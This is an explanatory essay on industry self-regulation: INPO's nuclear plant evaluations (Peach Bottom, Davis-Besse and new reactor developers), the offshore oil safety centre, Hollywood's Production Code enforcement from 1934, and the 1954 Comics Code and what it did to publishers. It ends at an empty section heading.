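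This part of the system is co-regulation, since the NRC observes the board's sessions and reviews the process every year. A plant that lost its accreditation would have to convince the NRC by other means that it met the rule, so the board's decisions are much harder to ignore than advice.

INPO treats almost everything else as confidential. Members may not pass its evaluation reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and should keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly to evaluators only if they trust that the information will stay private.

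In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for reports on plant events that INPO had given the agency on condition that it did not publish them. The NRC refused, and the group sued. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency by seven votes to four. It held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily, if the company would not normally release it to the public. INPO could therefore give the NRC such reports without their becoming public.

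INPO's confidentiality has an exception for breaches of federal regulations. If INPO discovers one, it first tells the utility's managers so that they can report it to the NRC. If they don't, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC finds out.

### How pressure reached the top of Philadelphia Electric

The Peach Bottom papers show how slowly these methods can work. INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant in December 1984 and told Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, James Lee Everett. A year later it gave the plant a 5, the lowest score. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that standards were unacceptably low, and later complained that management had been defensive at the exit meeting. In April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to speak to Everett in private. The plant's score improved to 4 that autumn.

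The NRC had not managed any better. It penalized the plant three times in 1983 and 1984 for staff errors, and described the plant's record on following procedures and paying attention as poor. In 1986 the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express his concern.

Philadelphia Electric then hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control-room crews more professional. The engineers saw the crews misbehaving and told the company's managers, but nothing changed, so they went to the NRC. The agency confirmed that operators had slept on duty, played video games and sometimes left the control-room area unattended. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

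In its recovery plan, the company put most of the blame on the plant. INPO disagreed, and in August Pate told a committee of the company's directors that the plan might satisfy the NRC but would not bring lasting change, because head office had not changed. In September INPO scored the plant 5 again. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the committee's chairman that the crews' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He held Everett's office responsible for some of the failures, and pointed out that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at head office had been held accountable.

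Pate also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant and to the NRC's chairman. When Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of the industry. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). By October he had also left the board, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

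Three Mile Island Alert calls Everett's departure a direct result of INPO's criticism. The order of events supports this, but the plant had already been closed for nine months under the NRC's order when Pate wrote, and a company spokesman later put the total cost of the shutdown at $300 million. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described the $1.25 million fine that followed as the largest in the NRC's history, but it was small by comparison. The NRC credited "considerable prodding" from itself and outside organisations for the company's eventual change of course. The NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that Everett's successor, Joseph Paquette, confirmed that the shutdown order had been necessary.

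INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the order. But for fifteen months after INPO first gave the plant its lowest score, Everett kept his job and the company kept its licence to run the reactors. INPO could diagnose the management failure more precisely than the NRC did, and could report it to directors and insurers, but it took the NRC to stop the plant. The shutdown was costly, which gave the company's board a reason to listen to what INPO had been telling its executives for years.

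### Better performance, and other explanations for it

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it produces. Claims Journal reported that it was about 60 per cent in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and above 90 per cent in each of the three years before August 2010. INPO put the median above 93 per cent at the end of 2024.

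Emergency shutdowns, which the industry calls scrams, have also become less common. Their rate hit record lows two years in a row, then rose in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO traced much of the increase to a few systems, including the pumps that supply water to make steam, the turbine generators and the main transformers, and asked members and suppliers to fix them. INPO also aims to halve events with serious consequences by 2030, compared with 2021, but its accounts of recent progress are not quite consistent. In January 2025 it wrote that the goal was "proving to be challenging". A year later, its executive Jeff Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten the target every year.

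*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's influence in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A safer plant can also be more profitable, since Place estimates that recovering from even a simple scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) costs about $10 million. That makes compliance easier to explain than in industries where following a code reduces members' sales.

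Still, it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. After 1979 the NRC also required better training, emergency procedures and control rooms, and every plant had to meet these rules while it was adapting to INPO. Every operator joined INPO, which is one of its great strengths but leaves no group of similar American plants outside it for comparison.

The timing suggests other causes as well. The average capacity factor was only about 58 per cent in 1985, according to federal energy statistics, and most of the rise came after 1990. During the 1990s owners closed several weak plants, which raised the average. When states opened their electricity markets to competition late in the decade, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that specialised in running large fleets. These companies earned the market price for every unit of electricity, which gave them a strong incentive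 to keep outages short.

Capacity factors also measure reliability better than they measure safety, since a plant can run steadily while a hidden fault gets worse. The absence of another meltdown is also limited evidence that safety improved. In 1985, the NRC estimated a 50 percent chance of a severe accident over twenty years. If that estimate was right, the country had about a 25 percent chance of getting through forty years without one even if nothing improved.

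### Davis-Besse and the objection to secrecy

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the operators would have had to rely on emergency systems.

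The corrosion went on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it, even though INPO evaluated plants regularly and the NRC had inspectors based at the site. Having two sets of inspectors did not help because both trusted what the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, told them about its maintenance. The NRC had also considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let FirstEnergy wait until February.

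INPO made sensible corrections, but only after the failure. In 2003 it responded to corrosion from leaks of this kind by starting special review visits, in which experts examine the integrity of the reactor's cooling system. In 2004 it issued principles for a strong safety culture, meaning one in which staff and managers put nuclear safety first.

Critics of INPO's secrecy can cite Davis-Besse. Because INPO does not publish its scores, outsiders cannot routinely check whether plants with good scores are less likely to have serious problems later. They also cannot see whether a company ignored a concern that INPO raised. People who live near a plant have an interest in knowing both. Pennsylvania's government spent months trying to persuade Philadelphia Electric to hand over information about Peach Bottom, then ordered the company and INPO to release their files on the plant in September 1988.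 The company appealed, and the state got access only under an agreement in February 1989.

INPO replies that publicity would destroy the candor that makes its inspections useful. If staff expected their remarks to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, they would say less, and evaluators would write more cautiously. INPO also argues that if outsiders misused its reports, it would find it harder to get information from members and to point out their weaknesses frankly. The NRC provides some outside scrutiny, because its employees can observe evaluations if the member agrees, and INPO gives the agency some of its operating data.

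This defence is strong for interviews and raw visit notes but weaker for scores several years old, which INPO could publish without exposing anyone who spoke to its evaluators. Secrecy also makes the public more dependent on the NRC, and even some of the agency's own staff have at times doubted its independence. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure".

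### Reactor start-ups outside the institute

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho in April 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He credited it with the high levels of safety and reliability at today's plants. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

Nieh has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans to reduce NRC inspections. But if operators behave well partly because the NRC is watching, their record under close inspection does not show how they would behave with fewer inspections. At Peach Bottom, INPO's private warnings had not been enough. A lighter NRC presence would leave more of the oversight to INPO just as companies with no history of cooperating with it enter the business.

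Dozens of organisations are exploring new reactors in the United States, and most have never built one. Nine companies were in a Department of Energy pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. When Camacho wrote, only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics considered it "too early" to commit fully because it did not know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Its adviser added that INPO's model might need changes to suit such reactors.

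The companies hesitate for several reasons. Scott Morris said newcomers question any cost that does not directly help them make money, and have not seen the gains in reliability that persuaded older utilities. Place told Gallier developers also want to protect their designs, so INPO has been drawing up confidentiality agreements with them. By April it had signed them with seven companies that were not yet in the supplier programme, which had eleven members. Many start-ups are also still years from generating electricity, so those that refuse to join at the design stage may still join before they run a reactor.

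Even so, the old operators have good reason to worry. An accident at a start-up's reactor could turn the public against every nuclear plant, and a firm outside INPO would free-ride on its members' reputation. Some of the pressure on newcomers will come from insurers, who consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Companies that license their plants under either of the NRC's two established sets of rules will also have to meet the training rule, and INPO is adapting its accreditation to suit them. Start-ups that build under the Department of Energy's authority can postpone that requirement, and INPO had not decided what role it would play at their sites.

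### The offshore oil industry's imitation

INPO's reputation spread beyond nuclear power after April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and began the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Barack Obama appointed a commission, which invited INPO officials to a meeting that August. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said it might propose a similar body for oil companies, in addition to strong federal regulation. Michael Morris of American Electric Power thought such a body would have spread lessons about well pressure and drilling practices long before the accident.

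In January 2011 the commission recommended that the oil industry create its own safety body. It warned against putting the body inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, because a safety body needed to be independent of people who campaigned against regulation. Two months later the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety. It promised to keep the centre separate from its lobbying, but it remained responsible for both. INPO, by contrast, stays out of public campaigns and legislative work for nuclear power, partly to protect its credibility.

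The centre also took on a narrower task than the institute. It shares lessons from incidents and accredits outside firms that audit companies' safety-management systems. It does not send competitors' staff to score each rig from 1 to 5, or make the chief executive of a company with a badly run rig explain the score to the other chief executives.

The oil industry would have had difficulty copying that part of INPO. In 1979 most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies that could share technical information without helping a competitor. Oil companies bid against one another for drilling rights and guard what they know about geology and equipment. Several companies may also work on a single well, including the operator, the rig's owner and specialist contractors, so no one chief executive is clearly responsible for it.

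A 2013 federal rule required offshore operators to have accredited outside firms audit their safety systems, but it did not require them to join the centre.

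## Why did Hollywood enforce its own censorship code from 1934?

The big Hollywood studios adopted a censorship code in 1930 but enforced it strictly only from 1934, when a Catholic boycott and the prospect of federal control threatened them just after years of heavy losses. Unlike the offshore oil companies, the studios could also keep a rule-breaker's product from most customers.

### Films without free speech

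Chicago began censoring films in 1907, and several states set up their own boards in the 1910s. A board could ban a film or order cuts before the public saw it. The Mutual Film Corporation, a Detroit distributor, challenged Ohio's 1913 censorship law. It objected to the fee and the inconvenience, but by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, its main argument was free speech. That argument took up 51 of the 63 pages in Mutual's brief, according to the historian Clayton Koppes in *Show Stoppers*.

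The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the film company in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). Justice Joseph McKenna called film exhibition "a business pure and simple". He accepted that films could convey ideas, but thought them "capable of evil", partly because men, women and children watched them together. For the next 37 years, free-speech guarantees did not protect films from state or city censors.

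In 1922 the largest companies formed a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays, the US postmaster general, to run it. People soon called the association the Hays Office. That year Massachusetts held a referendum on creating a state censorship board. Hays organised the opposition, at an estimated cost of $150,000, and voters rejected the board by 563,173 to 208,252. No state passed a major censorship law after that.

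But Hays could not get rid of the boards that already existed. Seven states and many cities had them, and the film historian Richard Maltby estimates in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that more than 60 per cent of domestic sales came from places with official censors. The studios' own rules could forestall new censorship laws, but they did not replace the existing ones.

Hays worried more about antitrust law than about censorship. The largest companies made films, distributed them and owned the cinemas that showed them. According to the history of the association published by Flinders University Library, its central concern was that strict enforcement would break these companies up.

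### Why the studios evaded the early rules

In 1927 the association published a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", compiled from the cuts that state and foreign censors already demanded. Its Studio Relations Committee, a small office in Hollywood under Jason Joy, advised producers on the list but could not make them follow it. Joy's best argument was that they would save money by not filming scenes that censors would remove.

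Sound made such cuts more damaging, because removing part of a print put the picture out of sync with the recorded dialogue. Producers wanted firmer guidance. Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of a film trade paper, recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to draft a fuller code, and the association adopted a version of it in March 1930. The code required films to uphold correct standards of life and never to win the audience's sympathy for crime or sin. It also set detailed rules on murder, sex, costume, religion and many other subjects.

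The enforcement procedure was weak. At first, studios did not have to submit scripts, and if a studio disputed Joy's verdict on a film, a "jury" of production heads from the member companies decided. Each juror knew that the others might judge his own film next. The association made script submission compulsory in September 1931 but kept the jury.

The Depression gave studios a strong reason to evade the rules. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933. According to Koppes, Warner Bros. lost $14 million in 1932, and RKO, Paramount, Fox and Universal went bankrupt. A studio could make quick money from a daring film, while the whole industry bore the risk of new censorship. Koppes compares the studios to cartel members who undercut one another, but with sex instead of lower prices. In September 1932, Joy counted 24 films about illicit sex among the 111 in production.

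Maltby disputes the usual story that the studios ignored the Code. For a time Warner Bros. submitted neither scripts nor finished films, but other studios cooperated, and the Code led censor boards to order 30 to 50 per cent fewer cuts. Many studios followed the letter of the rules while evading their purpose, for example by letting a heroine enjoy an affair for most of a film and then punishing her for it.

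*Queen Christina*, a Greta Garbo film made by MGM, showed how little the office could do when a studio ignored it. Joseph Breen, who by then ran the office, wanted to remove a long bedroom sequence between the Swedish queen and a Spanish envoy. The historian Thomas Doherty recounts in Reason's *A Code Is Born* that the producer ignored several letters about the scene. When Breen rejected the film, the producer appealed and the jury overruled Breen. The film was already playing in New York while they argued.

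### The campaign of 1934

Breen, a Catholic publicist who had worked for the association since 1930, concluded that the producers would obey the code only under outside pressure, so he helped create it. He corresponded secretly with Quigley and several priests, and helped write a speech in which the Pope's representative called for a Catholic campaign against immoral films. In April 1934 a committee of American bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members signed a pledge to avoid films that offended "decency and Christian morality".

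Philadelphia's cardinal went further and told Catholics to avoid the cinema altogether. Maltby cites reports that receipts there fell by 40 per cent. Koppes puts the drop at 15 to 20 per cent and says it mainly hurt independent neighbourhood cinemas. Either drop was alarming to companies with large debts. According to Maltby, Philadelphia was a deliberate choice because Warner Bros., the last studio holding out against Breen, owned many cinemas there.

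The federal government was also applying pressure. By the end of 1932, nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of films. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt's National Industrial Recovery Act put the film business, like other industries, under a legally binding code of business practice, and members of Congress considered bills to create a federal film censor. On a visit to Hollywood in January 1934, Sol Rosenblatt, the official responsible for the industry, told film advertisers that he opposed government control of film content, but that the industry was "set for plenty of trouble" if it did not face the facts.

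On 13 June 1934 the association's board replaced the Studio Relations Committee with the Production Code Administration, which had a larger staff and Breen as its director. The board abolished the producers' jury and heard appeals itself in New York, where company executives cared more about the industry's finances than about a colleague's film. It introduced a certificate of approval, and member companies agreed not to release or distribute any film without one. Harry Warner wired his studio that he would fire anyone who defied Breen, including his own brother.

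### From script to certificate

The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934) sets out how scripts were reviewed. The studio sent Breen's office the script in confidence, and the staff replied within 72 hours with a list of whatever broke the Code or was likely to upset censors elsewhere. The office could not formally ban a script, but a studio that ignored its advice might have to reshoot scenes later.

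After filming, the studio submitted the picture to Breen's office before sending the negative to be printed. If Breen's staff found a violation, they had to specify it in writing, and the studio could not release the film until it had made the changes. The studio could appeal to the board, whose decision was final, but appeals were rare and seldom succeeded. Once the office approved the film, it issued a certificate, which appeared on every print.

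The review of *His Girl Friday*, a comedy about newspaper reporters, went smoothly, as was typical. On 24 August 1939 Breen wrote to Columbia Pictures that the script was mostly acceptable. He wanted the studio to remove the word "lousy" and any suggestion that one character was a prostitute. He also warned that British censors would not accept an insane character. He advised filming an alternative to a scene with a gallows, because places without capital punishment usually cut such scenes. In a separate letter he worried that the script would offend journalists.

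Five days later Breen met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to make the condemned man "a confused soul" instead of insane, and to cut the drunken reporters. Many of Breen's objections were attempts to predict what other censors would do and to avoid a quarrel with the press, and had little to do with the Code. Anticipating these problems made his office useful to studios even when they resented its rules.

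Films that Breen rejected took longer to get a certificate. On 2 June 1934 he turned down Mae West's *It Ain't No Sin*. Paramount re-edited it to his satisfaction within four days, but New York's state censors rejected it on 22 June. After further changes, the film received its certificate in mid-August under a safer title, *Belle of the Nineties*.

The association could in theory fine a company $25,000 for breaking the new rules. Maltby calls this window dressing because the association never publicized the fine or tried to collect it, and collecting it would probably have breached antitrust law.

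Losing access to cinemas was a much worse penalty. The major companies owned only about 20 per cent of American cinemas, but these included the big city-centre ones that showed new films first, and they took between 50 and 80 per cent of the revenue. A film without a certificate could expect no bookings there. It also lost access to the majors' distribution networks, so independent producers had to submit their films too, and some later challenged the arrangement in antitrust suits. The companies that had written the code owned these cinemas and distributors, whereas the gatekeepers in the comics trade or in retailing are separate businesses that may lose interest in a code.

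In a 1944 printing of its pamphlet, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America claimed that every major company and 99 per cent of the others used Breen's office. But it described the service as purely voluntary.

### The law, the boycott and the cinemas

Historians disagree about which pressure mattered most. Doherty thinks both the church and the government mattered. Only the church was rallying millions of people to stay away from films, but Congress was considering federal censorship. He suggests that if Hollywood placated the bishops, the other threats might recede. The trade paper *Variety* linked Breen's formal promotion in February 1934 to Rosenblatt's visit a few days earlier. A government monograph, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), credited the stricter regime with defeating attempts to write censorship into law.

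Koppes gives more weight to business motives. In his view, the Production Code Administration gave the studios the discipline every cartel needs by stopping any studio from gaining an advantage with an illicit film. He thinks the church could not have kept up a national boycott for long, but that even a short one would have been ruinous after the losses of 1932 and 1933.

Maltby doubts that the boycott forced the studios to give in. Breen had won over most of them by March 1934, before the Legion existed, and the Legion's organisers meant to frighten producers without doing major economic damage. Hays also wanted stricter enforcement and used the campaign to get it. Maltby thinks the studios had more to fear from action against their trade practices, particularly "block booking", which forced independent cinemas to buy films in packages. Conceding on morals hurt the studios less than conceding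 on block booking, and it separated religious reformers from the cinema owners who had been campaigning alongside them.

The threat of censorship laws alone cannot explain the timing. States had been free to censor films since 1915, and for nearly twenty years the studios had responded with advice and a code they could evade. The federal threat of 1933 was new, but it came at the same time as the Catholic campaign and the studios' worst losses, so we cannot tell from the events of 1934 which was decisive.

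Later years help to separate the effect of outside threats from that of the studios' market control. The government abandoned its industrial codes in 1935, and the public alarm over films had largely subsided. The studios still obeyed Breen through the 1940s, when attendance reached 90 million a week and they were under much less financial pressure. State censors and the Legion were still active, so outside pressure never disappeared, but the studios' hold on distribution and cinemas was the most constant part of the system. The threats of 1933 and 1934 probably explain why the studios accepted strict enforcement, and the studios' control of the market explains much of why enforcement lasted.

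The difference came mainly from changes in who heard appeals and in what happened to a film without approval. The Code's wording played little part. Its general principles and main prohibitions were the same in 1933 and 1935, but in August 1934 Breen reported that he had never seen such a high proportion of acceptable scripts.

Maltby warns against exaggerating the break in 1934. Accounts of the wild years before it often rely on about 25 films, roughly 1 per cent of Hollywood's features in the period. Joy's successor had already tightened enforcement in the spring of 1933, when the wording of letters changed from "it is recommended" to "it is inadmissible". The code's text did not change then either, so this supports the same conclusion. Tastes may also have shifted. The success of *Little Women* in late 1933 persuaded executives that wholesome films could make money, and some of the cleaner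 films that followed would probably have appeared without Breen.

### How the Code lost its hold

Antitrust law, which Hays had feared from the start, eventually removed the Code's main support. In July 1938 the Justice Department sued the major companies, alleging among other things that they used the Code to censor the whole industry and hold back innovative competitors. An internal review for Hays then recommended that Breen's office judge films on decency and fairness, and stop deciding whether controversial subjects were desirable. This legal pressure made Breen's staff more cautious about objecting to political films such as *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*.

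The government settled the suit temporarily in 1940 and revived it after the war. In the Paramount case of 1948, the Supreme Court ruled against the studios, and the decrees that followed made the largest companies separate their cinemas from production and distribution. The separated cinemas had less reason to turn away a profitable film that lacked a certificate. They also needed customers, because television helped to cut attendance in half by the mid-1950s.

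The legal threat weakened soon afterwards. New York's censors had banned *The Miracle*, an Italian film, as blasphemous, and Joseph Burstyn, an independent distributor of foreign films, challenged the ban in court. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected films. State boards could still censor films, but their decisions became much easier to challenge, so studios had less need for Breen's predictions of what the boards would do.

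In 1953 the producer Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mildly risqué comedy, without a certificate and made money. He did it again in 1955 with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a drama about heroin addiction. Both films followed the Paramount and Burstyn rulings, so they cannot show whether the studios' loss of their cinemas or the weakening of the censors did more to undermine the Code. The association kept the Code, with revisions, until it introduced age ratings in 1968.

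### What the Code kept off the screen

The Code banned any portrayal of sexual relationships between Black and white people, and even a hint of "sex perversion", a term that covered homosexuality. It also banned venereal disease as a subject and scenes of childbirth. Filmmakers learned to suggest an adulterous affair in ways that adults understood and children did not, and Breen often helped them. The ban on interracial relationships left much less room for such bargaining because it ruled out the relationship itself.

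Breen's office also discouraged political criticism. Breen defended rejecting material that made a US senator a villain or showed police officials as dishonest. He suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" in *Winterset* to soften what he saw as radical propaganda. Other decisions are harder to blame on the Code. In 1936 MGM dropped a film of *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about an American dictatorship, after spending $200,000 on the rights. Lewis saw a threat to free speech, but Maltby attributes the decision to the industry's dependence on foreign markets.

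The association's list of forbidden language, as amended in 1939, shows its priorities. It barred Breen's office from approving "lousy" and "nerts", but for ten racial and ethnic slurs, the same section said only that the office "may take cognizance" of the offence they caused, particularly to audiences abroad.

The system could enforce humane rules just as well. In December 1940 the board banned the "running W", a device for tripping horses, and told Breen's office to refuse a certificate to any film whose makers had apparently used a similar device cruelly. It also required members to consult the American Humane Association when they filmed animals. But the certificate requirement also kept interracial couples off the screen, and effective enforcement made the Code more harmful on that subject.

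## What did the Comics Code of 1954 do to comics and their publishers?

The Comics Code of 1954 drove horror comics off American newsstands within months, and for decades it kept most other comics suitable for young children. It also helped put several publishers out of business, although television and distributors' troubles probably did more to shrink the industry. The publishers got the idea of a censor partly from Hollywood, but unlike the film studios, they did not own the businesses that refused to carry or show unapproved work.

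### The failed code of 1948

In 1948 American publishers sold about 50 million comic books a month, and some towns had passed ordinances against selling crime comics to children. That July a group of publishers formed the Association of Comics Magazine Publishers, adopted six short rules and issued a seal for members' covers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) reports that only 12 major publishers, who produced a third of the country's comics, joined.

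Dell, the largest publisher, refused to join. It sold Bugs Bunny and Lone Ranger comics and had never published crime or horror. It had a better reputation than many of the members and feared they would free-ride on it. Helen Meyer, its vice-president, later told senators that crime publishers would have used Dell "as an umbrella", because newsdealers had no time to check each comic and would have seen the same seal on all of them.

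Members soon began to leave, some because they disliked being associated with cruder publishers. William Gaines, who ran Entertaining Comics (EC), said he resigned mainly because his share of the costs would have been $2,000 and few other publishers had joined, but the association's lawyer said Gaines would not meet the code. By 1950 the association could no longer afford to review comics before publication. The remaining members kept printing the seal, and Senate investigators found it on crime and horror comics that nobody had reviewed.

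### Wertham, Gaines and the senators

Between 1950 and 1953 the number of comics titles more than doubled, from about 300 to over 650. By 1954 crime and horror made up about a fifth of output. Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, had campaigned for years to ban the sale of comics to children, arguing that children copied the characters and became less sensitive to violence. In spring 1954 he published *Seduction of the Innocent*. Amy Kiste Nyberg, who has written a history of the Code, thinks his campaign prompted the Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency to begin its inquiry into the media with comics. The senators cited letters from worried parents.

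Gaines volunteered to testify when the hearings opened in New York on 21 April. A lawyer for the subcommittee asked whether he would leave anything out of a comic because a child should not see it. Gaines said his only limit was good taste. Senator Estes Kefauver then showed him an EC cover of a man holding a bloody axe and a woman's severed head. According to the transcript, *Testimony of William M. Gaines*, Gaines replied that it was in good taste for a horror comic. He said a cover in bad taste might show the man holding the head a little higher, so that blood could be seen dripping from the neck. The *New York Times* put his testimony on its front page.

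The senators could do little to publishers directly, because the First Amendment protected comics as it did other printed matter. The Supreme Court had overturned a state law against crime literature in 1948, as History Matters notes. In its March 1955 report, the subcommittee rejected government censorship and doubted that it would work. Canada had outlawed crime comics in 1949. They almost disappeared from newsstands within a year or two, but sex magazines took their place and the crime comics later returned.

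Congress could more easily have banned tie-in sales, in which wholesalers withheld popular magazines from newsdealers who refused to stock horror comics. The subcommittee thought such a law unnecessary for the time being and referred the complaints to the attorney general.

States and cities posed a more immediate threat. In March 1954 the old publishers' association warned its members of more than twenty local actions against comics, including proposed ordinances in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. A New York legislative committee was drafting bills. Governor Thomas Dewey had repeatedly vetoed similar ones, but he left office at the end of the year.

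### How a comic earned its seal

Gaines called the meeting that led to the Code. He wanted publishers to find out whether comics caused delinquency, improve their public relations and head off legislation. The nine who came voted first to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles. The ban would have eliminated his best-selling comics, and he walked out. In September 1954 publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013), a chapter on the controversy, reports that 28 of 31 publishers had joined by December.

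The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to run its Comics Code Authority. He took the job on condition that members cancel their horror comics, so they dropped 35 titles before the association had written its rules. The 41 rules it adopted on 26 October covered much more than the six rules of 1948. One required that "in every instance good shall triumph over evil". Others banned vampires and werewolves, forbade disrespect for police and judges, and required artists to draw women "without exaggeration of any physical qualities". A general clause gave Murphy wide discretion by prohibiting anything else that offended good taste and went against the spirit of the Code.

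Publishers sent their original artwork to Murphy's office before printing. He and five reviewers checked the pictures and captions, then approved the story, asked for changes or rejected it. They stamped and microfilmed each approved page so they could compare it with the printed comic a few months later. Publishers promised to accept Murphy's decisions, whereas Hollywood studios could appeal to their association's board.

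By late December the reviewers had checked 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and ordered changes to 5,656 drawings, or about 14 per issue. TIME's *The Dior Horror Look* reported that a quarter of these changes made women less curvaceous. Artists also had to remove pools of blood and knives stuck in corpses. A comic usually contained three to five stories, so the reviewers rejected about 6 to 11 per cent of the stories, even though publishers had already dropped many of their horror titles.

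The seal had force because publishers depended on wholesalers. About 950 independent wholesalers and 400 branches of the American News Company supplied some 100,000 newsdealers. A publisher typically had to print at least 300,000 copies of an issue to have a chance of breaking even, and it could not distribute that many on its own. The senators had thought it impractical for wholesalers to act as censors, but the seal meant that wholesalers did not have to read the comics.

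John Goldwater, the association's president, said distributors would not block unsealed comics because doing so might be illegal. But according to Nyberg, wholesalers refused to carry them, except for Dell's comics and *Classics Illustrated*, whose publisher denied that it made comics. EC could not stay out of the association for long. It had earned only about $4,000 a month on sales of about $80,000, and cancelling its horror and crime titles in September had not satisfied distributors. Gaines joined the association near the end of 1954.

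### The dispute over "Judgment Day"

EC first published "Judgment Day" in 1953. In the story, an astronaut named Tarlton visits a planet of robots that hopes to join a galactic republic. He finds the robots segregated by colour and decides the planet is not ready. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, and readers see that he is Black.

In 1955 the Code Authority rejected a story planned for issue 33 of *Incredible Science Fiction*, so EC submitted "Judgment Day" in its place. Al Feldstein, who wrote it, took the story to Murphy. Feldstein, quoted by Popverse, recalled Murphy telling him, "It can't be a Black man." Feldstein protested that the character's race was the whole point of the story. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Incredible Science Fiction*, Gaines threatened to tell the press, Murphy backed down and the story ran.

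Nyberg has found at least three versions of the dispute. Gaines said the Authority cited its rule against ridiculing any race or religion, and that Murphy backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In a second version, EC never got approval and printed the seal anyway. In a third, EC's business manager remembered Murphy objecting to the robots instead, because he believed only humans had been given the ability to think.

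So we cannot be sure that race was the reason. But in all three versions the Authority turned down a story against prejudice, and no rule in the Code barred a Black hero. If Gaines's version is right, Murphy used a rule meant to prevent racism to block a story attacking segregation. Because publishers had promised to accept his decisions, they could do little except go public or sue.

EC's publisher, Gaines, resigned from the association on 25 October 1955, and EC soon stopped publishing comic books. He turned to *Mad*, which did not need the seal because it was a magazine.

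### The state laws that passed anyway

The Code did not prevent several state laws. In February 1955 Wertham appeared before New York's legislative committee with a bullwhip and a throwing knife he had ordered through an advertisement in a Code-approved comic. Murphy's office then confirmed that 47 comics had carried advertisements for a catalogue selling such weapons. Murphy called this an oversight and cancelled the advertisements.

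The publishers asked legislators to give the Code a fair trial, but in May Governor Averell Harriman of New York signed a ban on comics devoted mainly to crime, horror or violence, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. By July about a dozen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or allowed their sale only to adults. Bills had failed in nine other states. The Code may have helped defeat them, although many such bills had failed before it existed.

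The publishers had acted too late to discourage campaigners who were already organised, and the Code's early lapses gave them new evidence. The Senate subcommittee also kept up some pressure, warning in March that it would find "other ways and means" to protect children if the Code failed.

### How much of the collapse was the Code's fault?

In spring 1954 the Senate's investigators counted 676 titles from 112 companies, though many of the companies shared owners. By 1956 only about 250 titles were left. The Code's effect is clearest in horror, where publishers cancelled titles because Murphy demanded it. The Code also made crime and romance comics tamer, and they probably lost some older readers as a result.

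The industry's decline also had other causes. Sales were falling before the publishers adopted the Code, and that was one of their reasons for adopting it. Fiction House and several smaller publishers went out of business in 1954, before the Code's seal was common. The market was also overcrowded. Gaines told the senators that no retailer had room for all of the roughly 500 titles he thought were on sale.

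Dell is a useful comparison because it never submitted its comics to Murphy. It sold 435 million copies in 1953, 40 million more than the year before, and kept its distribution through the crisis. But sales of one of its titles, *Walt Disney's Comics and Stories*, fell from about three million copies an issue in 1953 to about one million in 1960. The Code cannot have caused that fall directly, and television is the most likely cause. One title is weak evidence for a whole industry, but the fall suggests that comics would have lost much of their audience even without censorship.

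Publishers were also hurt by the loss of their distributors. EC's distributor went bankrupt, according to Weird Retro's *Judgment Day! EC Comics Against Comic Code Racism*, so the Code was not the only reason Gaines gave up comics. In 1957 the American News Company, the largest distributor, left the wholesale magazine business after an antitrust case and the loss of major clients. Atlas, which later became Marvel, had relied on American News and had to cut its output to about eight comics a month, even though it had followed the Code.

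### What Wertham did to his evidence

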